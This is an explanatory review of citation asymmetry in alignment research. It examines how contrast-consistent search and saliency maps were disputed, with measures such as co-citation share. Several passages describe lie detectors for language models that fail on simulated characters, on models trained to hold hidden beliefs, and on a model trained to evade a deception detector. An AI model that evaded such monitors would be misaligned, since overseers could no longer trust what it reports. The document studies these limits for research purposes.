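# How often alignment research claims and the papers refuting them are cited

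## What citation asymmetry means and how it is measured

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues published "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", on why tiny changes to an image can fool an image classifier. Preetum Nakkiran disputed the paper the same year in the online journal Distill with "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that Nakkiran's reply has 2% as many citations as the original paper, but they don't say which database they used or when they counted.

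Citation asymmetry occurs when later authors keep citing a result but leave out the work that disputes it. It matters in AI alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because newcomers learn a field largely by following citations. Someone who reads about a technique in ten recent papers, none of which mentions that it failed a later test, has no particular reason to look for that test. Nobody seems to have counted how common this is across alignment research. The available evidence consists of a handful of cases, some counts from machine learning, and a larger literature from other sciences. Comparing them requires consistently defined terms, because a fiftyfold citation gap between two papers can mean quite different things.

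### Claims and the works that dispute them

An *original claim* is the positive result that a later paper disputes, not the rest of the paper that reports it. For example, "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) is mostly about training a language model on people's preferences between summaries. It also contains a formula about best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a scoring model picks the best. According to the formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the picked answers and the model's ordinary answers is log n − (n − 1)/n. Stiennon and colleagues derived this as an equality, but later papers showed that it is only a loose upper bound, as Schaeffer and colleagues recount.

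A trivial case shows that the equality is false. If a model always writes the same answer, picking the better of two answers changes nothing, so the true distance is 0, but the formula gives log 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19. This error doesn't affect the rest of the paper.

A *critique* is any later work that disputes an original claim, whether or not it succeeds. A *refutation* is a critique that shows the original claim to be false or unsupported. The best-of-n critique is a refutation, but many others are not, as the dispute over "model collapse" shows. Shumailov and colleagues argued in Nature in 2024 that generative models will degrade as they train on the output of earlier models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues answered that the experiments trained each new model only on its predecessor's output, and that the degradation mostly goes away when real data is included. Schaeffer and colleagues,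 some of whom wrote the critiques, grant that models collapse when trained only on their predecessors' output, but deny that this assumption is realistic. That may be a good argument against the forecast, but it doesn't refute the experimental result. Nakkiran's reply is a similar critique. As the "too" in its title suggests, some adversarial examples can be bugs while others are features.

A *failed replication* is a repeat of a study that does not find the original result. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) describes a famous one, on "ego depletion", the idea that using willpower on one task leaves less for the next. The 1998 original had 67 participants and found an effect of about two standard deviations. The replication had 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories and found an effect of 0.04, with a confidence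 interval that includes zero. But the replicators used a modified, computer-based version of the task, so defenders can argue, and some have, that the effect depends on the procedure. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) supports the general point that a result can fail to replicate without anything being wrong with it. It also distinguishes replication, which takes new data, from reproduction, which means getting consistent results from the same data and code. A machine learning result can fail to replicate or fail to reproduce.

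A *retraction* is a formal notice by a journal or a paper's authors that readers should no longer rely on the paper. Retraction is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, counts clear evidence of unreliable findings as a ground for retraction, but Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* also lists plagiarism, duplicate publication and unverifiable authorship. A journal can therefore retract a plagiarised paper whose findings are correct. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE tells editors to publish an "expression of concern" instead when concerns are credible but the evidence is still incomplete.

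Schaeffer and colleagues point out that machine learning conferences have no editorial board with the power to remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and that nothing can compel authors to withdraw one. A false claim can therefore stay in the proceedings indefinitely with no notice attached. A count of retractions in alignment research would be very low, and it would show almost nothing about how many errors the research contains.

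### Four measures

The *citation ratio* is the number of citations of the original divided by the number of citations of the critique, in one database and over one period. It measures how much more attention the original gets. The ratio is simple to compute but easy to misread, because papers may cite the critique for reasons unrelated to the original.

A citation ratio can make a critique look more influential than it was, as a case from Hardwicke and colleagues shows. A 2011 study on whether exposure to the American flag shifts people's political views had 54 citations in Web of Science by the end of 2019, while the replication that contradicted it had 316, a ratio of 0.17. But the replication project repeated thirteen different studies, and other researchers cited it for many different reasons. Only 15 papers in the sample cited both works.

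The *co-citation share* is the fraction of papers citing the original after the critique appeared that also cite the critique. It measures how often a reader who meets the original in a later paper will also meet the dispute there. The result depends on which citations are counted. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, studied over 3,000 published letters, each criticising a particular journal paper. They excluded self-citations and the criticised authors' replies, since a reply will cite both the paper and the letter. Hardwicke and colleagues excluded the year in which the replication appeared, because papers already in press could hardly have cited it.

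The next measure is the share of *uncritical citations*, which rely on a disputed claim without mentioning the dispute. It comes closest to capturing the main worry about citation asymmetry, that later authors build on a claim as if nobody had disputed it. Citation counts can't measure this, so someone has to read the *citation context*, the sentence or passage containing the citation, and decide what the citation is for. Hardwicke and colleagues did this for 604 articles. One coder marked each citation as favourable, equivocal, unfavourable or unclassifiable, a second coder checked the labels, and 31 of them (about 5%) were changed after discussion.

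*The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) discusses a short 1980 letter about opioid use among hospital inpatients. By 2017 the letter had over 600 citations, but fewer than 20% of the citing publications acknowledged that context. Many cited it as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe. These citations left out a limit on the original finding, whereas an uncritical citation leaves out a later dispute. Neither omission is visible in the raw citation count.

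The last measure is how much the critique changed the original's citations. Nobody can observe how often the original would have been cited without the critique, so researchers estimate it with a *matched comparison*, which sets criticized papers beside similar uncriticized ones. For each criticized paper, Chen, Murray and colleagues looked for a match from the same journal and field, published within a year of it, with a citation count within 5% when the letter appeared. They then compared how fast the two papers' citations grew over the next three years. Hardwicke and colleagues used a cruder comparison group, all articles from the same journal and year. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* compares a contrast group with 95 studies that other researchers had tried to replicate.

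Matching on citations is necessary because critics tend to pick highly cited papers, whose later citations differ from those of an average paper. Chen, Murray and colleagues concede that a criticized paper may still be less rigorous or more provocative than its match, and the data don't measure either trait. The estimate for a single pair of papers is also too noisy to be of much use.

### An invented example

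The following numbers are invented. An original paper has 400 citations, 300 of them from papers published after a critique of it appeared. The critique has 80 citations. Of the 300 later papers, 45 also cite the critique.

Dividing the original paper's 400 citations by the critique's 80 gives a raw ratio of 5. This overstates the asymmetry, because 100 of the 400 citing papers came out before the critique and couldn't have cited it. Counting only papers published since the critique, the ratio is 300/80, or 3.75. Of those 300 papers, 45 also cite the critique, so the co-citation share is 15%.

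The other 85%, or 255 papers, did not necessarily ignore the problem. Suppose somebody reads them and finds that 100 cite the original only as background, for example in a list of earlier work, without relying on the disputed claim. Then at most 155 papers, or about 52% of all the later papers, can be uncritical. The true number may be lower, because some of the 155 may mention the dispute but cite a different critique or none, and others may report their own tests of the claim.

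The 45 papers that cite both works may still misrepresent the criticism. Chen, Murray and colleagues mention a case in which authors frequently cited a critical article as support for the article it criticized.

To estimate the change in citations, suppose that similar uncriticized papers, which also had 100 citations at that age, collected 320 more on average over the same years. The original collected 300, so the critique would have reduced its citations by about 20, or 6%. That difference could be noise, depending on how widely the similar papers vary around 320.

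Researchers who sort citations by machine use the label "background" more broadly than the example does. In the example, it means only that the citing authors do not rely on the claim. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens search among background citations to find sentences that report another paper's results. A sentence like "earlier work showed that the method recovers X" could therefore carry that label and still repeat a disputed claim as fact, so a software label can't establish whether the citing authors rely on the claim.

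### What distorts the counts

Age is the most obvious distortion, and counting citations over the same period removes only part of it. An original paper can have years to become the standard reference before anyone objects. Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014), in *Positive psychology and romantic scientism*, report that the 2005 article they criticized, on a supposed critical ratio of positive to negative emotions, had over 350 scholarly citations before their critique came out in 2013. A new critique has no citations, while the original is already in other papers' reference lists, from which some authors copy references without reading the papers.

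Venue also affects how visible a critique is. A critique in Distill, or at a small conference on reproducibility, is less visible than a paper at one of the large machine learning conferences, and many critiques are never formally published. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a new training algorithm whose claimed advantage came from comparison with a badly tuned rival. The researcher who discovered this posted it on Twitter and never wrote a paper, because he thought the field would not value one. His critique may well be correct, but there is no paper whose citations a database could count.

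Citation databases differ in which documents they index and which references they record. Google Scholar automatically indexes documents across the web, including theses and reports, so it has wider coverage than traditional databases but less control over quality. OpenAlex, which anyone can download, is known to be missing references. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, found that 64% of its records, or 173.5 million works, had no references in November 2025. Some of these works, such as library guides, really have none. But when Borrego and Urbano checked one article by hand, only five of its nine references were in the record. OpenAlex also drops any reference to a document it does not index, whereas Web of Science and Scopus would keep a trace of it.

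However, *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (Culbert, Hobert and colleagues, 2024) found OpenAlex comparable to the two commercial databases on recent publications. This finding probably applies less well to alignment research, because the comparison covers works that all three databases hold, and much of alignment research consists of preprints and web publications that may not be among them.

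The effect of missing references depends on which ones are missing. If a database loses a citing paper's whole reference list, the original and the critique both lose a citation, and the ratio may still be about right. If it keeps the reference to a conference paper but drops the one to a web article, the co-citation share falls even though the citing paper cited both. This second kind of loss is the more worrying for alignment research, because many of its critiques are posts on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

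Semantic Scholar, a free search engine from the Allen Institute for AI, is the third common source. Its research corpus holds metadata for 136 million papers. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens removed papers that were not in English or lacked full text, which left about 42 million. For the other papers, researchers may be able to count citations but not read the sentences that contain them.

A paper's citations can also be split between duplicate records, because it may exist as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, and a database may keep a separate record for each version. Borrego and Urbano found an extreme case in OpenAlex, where one Nature article had 66,550 citations on the record that came from PubMed and 3,729 on the record that came from Nature. Nature's website showed 3,473. Even a small split can matter when a paper has few citations. If 30 of the invented critique's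 80 citations were on a second record that nobody noticed, the same-period ratio would rise from 3.75 to 6.

Some evidence is too scattered for any database to assemble. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the 2014 paper introducing Doc2Vec, a way of turning documents into lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, though they again don't name the database. They also say that its second author has stated publicly that the first author's results were not reproducible. To learn this, a reader has to piece together comments from across the internet or find the 2023 paper by Raff and Farris, who already did so.

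### Citing a paper and endorsing its claim

Even perfect citation counts would not separate belief in a paper from the many other reasons people cite it. *Societal citations undermine the function of the science reward system* (Li, Zeng and Fan, 2025) distinguishes substantive citing, where the earlier work shaped the new one, from rhetorical citing, which serves to persuade readers or make a text look complete. It refers to earlier studies in which more than a quarter of citations were perfunctory or nonessential.

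Anyone who uses a method, modifies it or compares a new one against it should cite the paper that introduced it, even if one of that paper's claims about the method was wrong. Researchers who train a model on human preferences have good reason to cite Stiennon and colleagues whether or not the best-of-n formula held up. Hardwicke and colleagues allowed for this by counting citations that refer only to a study's procedure as unclassifiable. Critics also have to cite what they criticize, so every critique adds at least one citation to the original's total and can make a heavily disputed method look more popular.

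Most critiques have no such source of steady citations. If Nakkiran's reply gives other researchers less to build on than the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, we should expect a lopsided ratio even if everyone in the field had read both. This makes the 2% figure less shocking, but it can't show that the figure is acceptable.

A low citation count is also no evidence, by itself, that a critique is wrong. Readers may never have come across it. Chen, Murray and colleagues think this is the most likely explanation for the low counts of the critical letters they studied. They found that papers citing both works tend to be closer in topic to the original than the other citing papers are. Researchers in a neighbouring field may cite the famous result without knowing that it has been disputed. Readers may also have found the critique and been unconvinced, which would be weak evidence against it, but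 the count alone can't show that this happened. A critique may even be so effective that people drop the subject and cite neither paper.

### The small check of recent papers

The three alignment cases are contrast-consistent search, which tries to read off what a language model takes to be true from its internal activations; saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a model's output; and sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's activations into separate, understandable features. For each case, we check up to twelve arXiv preprints from 2025 and 2026 that cite the original paper. We record whether each one also cites a named critique, and whether it treats the original claim as standing, as qualified or only as background. We name the papers so that readers can check them and disagree with our classifications. If there are fewer than eight papers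 for a case, we describe each one instead of giving a percentage.

The check works from the papers themselves, so it includes references to forum posts and web articles that a database would omit. It roughly estimates the co-citation share and the extent of uncritical citation, but it can't produce a citation ratio or show what would have happened without the critique.

The check uses a convenience sample of papers that were easy to find and open, which probably makes alignment researchers look more careful than they are. A search for papers on a technique turns up papers mainly about that technique, and the findings of Chen, Murray and colleagues suggest that those are the most likely to cite the critique too. A paper that cites only one critique may also have missed a better one. Judging whether a claim is "qualified" takes some interpretation, and this check had no second coder, unlike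 the work by Hardwicke and colleagues.

Twelve papers is also a very small sample. Even if they were drawn at random, finding that six cite the critique would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 21% to 79%. If none cited it, the true share could still be about a quarter.

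## Contrast-consistent search and its critiques

Language models often write false things even when they seem to have the information to get them right. They learn to imitate human text, including its mistakes, or to produce answers that human raters approve of, and raters miss errors. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this problem by reading answers from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, instead of from what it writes. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains without human-labelled answers. That was a large part of its appeal to alignment researchers, because people can't reliably label answers to questions that only a superhuman system could settle.

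### How the method works

CCS starts by turning each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", exactly one of which is right. Burns and colleagues call the two texts a contrast pair and treat them as a statement and its negation.

The model processes both texts, and CCS takes the activations at the last token (a word or part of one) of each. The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations comes from one text ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and has nothing to do with cats. To remove this difference, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and does the same with the "No" texts.

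A probe then turns each normalized activation into a number between 0 and 1. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. This one is linear, meaning that it takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant and squashes the result into the right range. Call its output p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. These should be the probabilities that each text is true. Training looks for the weights that make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

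loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by assigning 0.5 to every text, so Burns and colleagues added a confidence term, the square of the smaller probability, which is close to zero only if at least one of the probabilities is.

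Suppose the probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No". The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total loss of 0.05. A probe that output 0.5 for both would have a loss of 0.25. CCS then averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to get 0.85, so its final answer is "Yes".

Swapping the two outputs gives "Yes" 0.2 and "No" 0.9. The loss is still 0.05, but the final score is 0.15, which would mean that cats are not mammals. The loss formula doesn't include the correct answer, so training can't determine whether a high score means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues describe a way to determine this without labels in principle, but in their evaluations they used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test set. A CCS probe therefore can't score below 50%, and the evaluation uses a little information from the labels even though the training uses none.

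### The original result

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which covered tasks such as the sentiment of film reviews, the topic of news stories and common-sense reasoning. They compared CCS with zero-shot answering, which takes the answer the model assigns the higher probability when given the question. They also calibrated this baseline so that each answer came out half the time. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and calibrated zero-shot 67.2%, hence the paper's headline figure of 4%. Logistic regression, an ordinary classifier trained on the same activations with the correct labels, reached 83.7%.

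The average covers five of the six models. Burns and colleagues left out T0, where CCS scored 77.6% and zero-shot scored 90.5%, for the fair reason that T0 had already trained on nine of the ten datasets. Results on the other five were uneven. CCS beat zero-shot by 12.7 points on T5 but lost by 2.2 on RoBERTa, and without T5 the average gain is just under 2 points.

Starting prompts with wrongly answered questions cut UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations seem to have still contained the right answers when its outputs were wrong. Burns and colleagues add in a footnote that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the prompts may have hurt accuracy just by being unfamiliar.

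Burns and colleagues attributed CCS's success to truth having a consistency structure that few other features in a language model are likely to share. This explanation, which is separate from the accuracy figures, is the original claim that the critiques dispute. Another result in the paper gives reason to doubt it. They also tried a method that takes the difference between the two activations in each contrast pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most (the top principal component). This method doesn't use the consistency loss, yet it averaged 70.1% accuracy, only 1.1 points below CCS. They took this as a sign that truth is easy to find in activations. It could equally mean that the accuracy comes almost entirely from the contrast pairs rather than the loss.

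### The tests on negated statements

About half a year later, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS on Meta's LLaMA 30b in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They used plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy at three layers was 55.2%, 56.8% and 50.2%, where 50% is the worst possible score.

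The explanation is clear at two of the layers. At one of them, the probe gave an average score of 0.990 to sentences without a negation and 0.012 to sentences with one, although only about half of each group was true. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", which the normalization step is meant to prevent.

The paper's most quotable numbers come from its tests of supervised probes, not CCS. Following earlier work by Azaria and Mitchell, Levinstein and Herrmann trained these probes on labelled true and false statements. The probes scored 81% to 83% on scientific facts but only 37% to 41% on negated facts, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised their score on negated facts to between 53% and 60%. These results count against supervised probes but aren't evidence against CCS, so an author who quotes them against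 Burns and colleagues is citing the wrong result from a relevant paper.

The CCS test is less decisive than it looks. It used LLaMA, a decoder-only model (the type that writes text one token at a time), and CCS had already done poorly (about 62%) on GPT-J, the only decoder-only model in the original study. The probes behind the published numbers also had a hidden layer of 100 units, whereas the standard CCS probe is linear. This could matter because, once the averages are subtracted, a linear probe gives both kinds of sentence the same mean raw score, which should make it much harder for the probe to learn "contains a negation". However, Levinstein and Herrmann report similar results from their other set-ups, though they concede that a better normalization might fix the problem.

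Their conceptual argument doesn't depend on the experiment. Many properties besides truth are consistent across negations, such as being believed by most people. If most people believe that the earth is round, then most people don't believe that it isn't, so a probe that tracked common opinion would have a low loss on any question where opinion isn't split. It would also score well on most test sets, but it would be wrong where most people are wrong, which is where we would most want the method to work.

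Levinstein and Herrmann generalize the argument using probability theory. For any statement x and any property P, the probability that x is true and has P, plus the probability that x is false or lacks P, equals 1. This is correct, but not every such combination will pass CCS's consistency test, because CCS scores x and its negation with the same probe, and "x is false or lacks P" isn't the same as "the negation of x is true and has P". The common-opinion example does pass on most ordinary questions, though, and one good counterexample is enough to show that consistency doesn't guarantee truth.

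Levinstein and Herrmann make two further points about what a probe's output means. First, a probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, while one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the outputs toward the extremes however uncertain the model may be, so they shouldn't be read as the model's degrees of belief. Second, a probe can extract correct answers from activations that the model doesn't use as answers. Similarly, someone could forecast share prices well by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts would depend entirely on the uncle, but they wouldn't be his opinions. Levinstein and Herrmann raise this second point against supervised probes, but it seems an equally good objection to CCS.

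They still think that whether language models have beliefs is a largely empirical question, and they reject the best-known arguments that the models have none.

### The proof about arbitrary features

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research posted *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) a year after the original paper on contrast-consistent search. It proved that the worry about consistency was justified.

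The proof works for any yes-or-no property of questions, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters. If h is 1 when the property holds and 0 when it doesn't, a probe can output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence term is also 0 because one of the two outputs is always 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, yet it answers "yes" to every question with an even number of letters. "Are cats mammals?" and "Is Rome a country?" both have 14 letters, so the probe gets the first right and the second wrong, with zero loss on each.

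Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues prove a second theorem for ordinary probabilities. It shows that any probe can be altered to match any other way of answering the questions without changing its loss, once they correct a bias in the loss formula. Wherever the two disagree, both of the probe's outputs are replaced with one minus their value. In the earlier example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the answer changes from "yes" to "no". The consistency term stays at 0.01, but the original confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because it has an unmotivated bias toward low numbers, which is the bias they correct.

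These theorems show that a probe can have an excellent loss without finding knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't show that such a probe can be linear or that training would find it. For example, a language model may have no activation that tracks whether the number of letters is even. The probe that training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure. The theorems therefore remove the theoretical reason to expect CCS to find knowledge, but experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

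### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments in which they added distractions to the texts. In the simplest one, they asked Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. They trained each type of probe 50 times from different random starting points. The probes classified the reviews well without the extra words, but accuracy fell to 50% when the words were added, and many of the CCS probes perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts.

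*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for how a probe can detect "banana" even though the word appears in both halves of a contrast pair. The model may also represent a combined feature, such as "exactly one of these holds: the label is 'positive', the last word is 'banana'". This feature flips between the two halves of a pair, in opposite directions for banana and shed prompts. Its average over the dataset is therefore the same for both labels, so subtracting the averages doesn't remove it. A probe that picks it up has a low loss, and its final answers distinguish banana prompts from shed prompts.

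Real data wouldn't have the word "banana" added to it, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural test. They added a character called Alice, an expert whom everyone agrees with, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. On a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. They also acknowledge that the probes may not track anyone's opinion, since a probe could get the same score by checking whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the final label.

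In a subtler version, Alice never states an opinion on the text being classified. Instead, the prompt shows her classifying other texts by topic and always getting companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, though the probes did fairly well on other topics. This is the most worrying of the experiments for anyone who wants a lie detector, since the probe seems to track what a simulated character would say. The two other unsupervised methods tested mostly still gave the right answer.

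Farquhar and colleagues also varied the prompt without adding a distraction. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and told the model that a Professor Smith had instructions to take each question literally and avoid popular myths. Accuracy improved on Chinchilla, though other models showed less systematic differences. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions shouldn't matter if the probes are detecting what the model knows. However, Burns and colleagues had listed as a limitation that the model must actively evaluate whether a text is true, and perhaps the Professor Smith prompt gets it to do so. Users would then need to know which prompt has this effect, and finding out requires checking against correct answers.

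Farquhar and colleagues write that they have refuted the claims behind CCS. They did refute the claim that its loss singles out knowledge, but not the accuracy figures, and their own unmodified prompts gave results in line with those of Burns and colleagues. They also allow that contrast pairs may remain useful for studying models. CCS still often finds the right answers on simple datasets with an ordinary prompt, but the refutation removes the reason to trust it on questions where nobody can check the answers.

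### Repairs and replies

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix called cluster normalization. They average the two activations in each pair, cluster these averages, and normalize each cluster separately. If the clustering works, all the banana prompts fall into one cluster, where the effect of "banana" is constant, and subtracting the cluster's averages removes it. The pair averages shouldn't depend on which half of a pair is true, so the knowledge feature should remain.

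On Mistral-7B, a smaller open model, this helped a great deal with the distractions:

| Experiment on film reviews | CCS | CCS with cluster normalization | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words added | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion added | 56% | 77% | 85% |

Cluster normalization did not fix CCS's sensitivity to the prompt. On a set of true and false claims, CCS scored 66% with the default prompt and 76% with the Professor Smith prompt, and cluster normalization changed each score by no more than a point. Laurito and colleagues say their method can't separate a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

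Laurito and colleagues also found problems with the critique. They repeated the experiment with Alice and the companies on three models and failed to replicate the result, as both ordinary CCS and their own version scored high accuracy. In the test with Alice's stated opinion, most CCS probes on Mistral-7B did fall to chance, but only a few had learned her opinion. On other models her opinion often did distract the probes, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. The effect may depend on size, since all the models that Laurito and colleagues name are far smaller than Chinchilla. Still, citing the anti-capitalist Alice experiment without mentioning the failed replication is as uncritical as citing an original claim without mentioning its critiques.

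Later researchers kept the goal of learning without labels but changed the method. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces internal coherence maximization, which doesn't rely on a linear probe. In the version for large datasets, the model first labels every example, and the algorithm resolves any contradictions between the labels. The algorithm then splits the data into parts, trains the model on all but one, and has it relabel the part left out, repeating this for each part. The aim is a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. This is a much stricter requirement than consistency between a statement and its negation, and a banana detector would presumably be less likely to meet it.

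*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several related ones have matched the performance of training on correct labels. Its explanation is more modest than the one Burns and colleagues gave for CCS. It defines coherence as the probability the model assigns to a whole set of answers taken together, and treats preferring coherent answers as regularization, a way of favouring simple solutions so that a model doesn't overfit. On this account, coherence only needs to be a good guide when labels are scarce, even if it isn't unique to the truth.

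The objection about simulated characters still applies. Farquhar and colleagues expected future methods to avoid trivial distractions like the words "banana" and "shed" but to remain vulnerable to simulated characters, because a well-simulated character's beliefs are also coherent. In 2026, researchers publishing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog tested unsupervised methods on datasets built to be realistically difficult. One difficulty was a consistent feature more prominent than the truth, a more natural form of the banana problem. They tried two remedies, and both helped only partly.

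Other lie detectors have also had trouble with models playing characters. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many probes failed, particularly when they had to tell correct from incorrect answers by the same character. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and found that detectors using activations did much worse on them than on models that were only instructed to lie. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, so the title of Levinstein and Herrmann's 2023 paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, still seems accurate.

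### How later papers cite the dispute

Nobody seems to have published citation counts for Burns and colleagues and the two critiques from the same database on the same date, so there is no citation ratio for this case. A count would need to combine different versions of the papers. Burns and colleagues released theirs as a preprint and as a paper at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Levinstein and Herrmann also published *Still no lie detector for language models* in the journal *Philosophical Studies*.

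Burns and colleagues posted a revised version of the original paper in March 2024, after both critiques had come out, and its main text mentions neither. Authors seldom update a paper to discuss its critics, but the omission means readers have to learn about the dispute from papers that cite the original.

The small check of recent papers found only two for this case that clearly cite the original, and a percentage requires at least eight. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), on detecting deception, lists both Burns and colleagues and Levinstein and Herrmann in its references. This counts as a co-citation, though a reference list doesn't show whether the paper treats the original claim as still valid. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) also cites the original, but it is unclear whether it cites either critique, so it counts neither for nor against co-citation. It does acknowledge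 the limits of probes, since it reports training a model to evade the detector and recommends using the detector as one signal among several.

Laurito and colleagues' paper is too old for the check, but it shows how hard it can be to classify a citation. The citation in their abstract is qualified, since they introduce CCS and then add that irrelevant features "can mislead these probes", citing Farquhar and colleagues. When they describe the method, however, they state the original claim as fact, writing that "CCS extracts the latent knowledge within large language models". Later they cite Burns and colleagues as background, among several works showing that concepts are "often encoded as linear directions in activation space". Someone who coded single sentences could therefore find an uncritical citation in a paper written to repair CCS.

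Some specialists changed their stated views quickly. When Farquhar and colleagues wrote their critique, they could list several earlier ones, including some that had appeared only as forum posts. Burns commented on their drafts. Their team at Google had hoped to build a deception detector out of CCS. By the time they published, five of the six authors had polled themselves and thought it more than 95% likely that CCS would not directly help make AI systems safe. They were about 70% confident of the same for the wider family of consistency-based methods.

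The critiques all appeared within about a year of the original paper. Without yearly counts, it is impossible to tell whether citations lagged behind, because a running total can only go up.

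## Saliency maps and the tests that some of them failed

The dispute over saliency maps is older than the one over contrast-consistent search and probably much better known. If a network labels a photo "junco" (a small bird), a saliency map that highlights the bird suggests that the network recognised it, while a map that highlights the branch suggests that the network relies on the background. These inferences are justified only if the map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some popular methods give almost the same map for a network that has learned nothing as for a trained one.

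### Four ways to make a map

The simplest method calculates how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the network's score for its predicted class. The map is brightest where this gradient is largest. For a toy model that computes 3x₁ − x₂ from two pixels, the gradient is (3, −1), so the first pixel counts as three times as important as the second. On real photos these maps tend to be noisy (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

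Software computes gradients backward, from the network's output through each layer to the input. Many layers contain ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Guided backpropagation changes the backward calculation by also turning negative gradients into zero at each ReLU. Its maps look more appealing than plain gradients, but Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, see no clear sense in which they are better.

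Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2017) works at a coarser level. Image networks contain feature maps, grids that record where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM usually takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and weights each one by the average gradient of the class score over that map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero.

Suppose one feature map responds to beaks and has a weight of 2 for the class "junco", while another responds to sky and has a weight of −1. A spot with a beak activation of 3 and no sky gets 2 × 3 = 6. A spot with a sky activation of 4 and no beak gets −1 × 4 = −4, which Grad-CAM sets to 0. The result is a blurry patch over the beak. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying this patch, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map.

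*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to address a weakness of plain gradients, which can be zero even for an input that contributed to the score. For example, if a score rises one for one with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at x = 2 is 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, often a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.5 and the result is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the amount the score rose. A simpler method, gradient × input, multiplies each pixel by its plain gradient.

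### The two tests

An edge detector, a standard tool for finding sharp transitions in an image, would outline the junco without using any network. Adebayo and colleagues showed that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. People who expect the network to rely on the bird may accept the outline as an explanation, so the researchers needed a test that doesn't depend on whether a map looks sensible.

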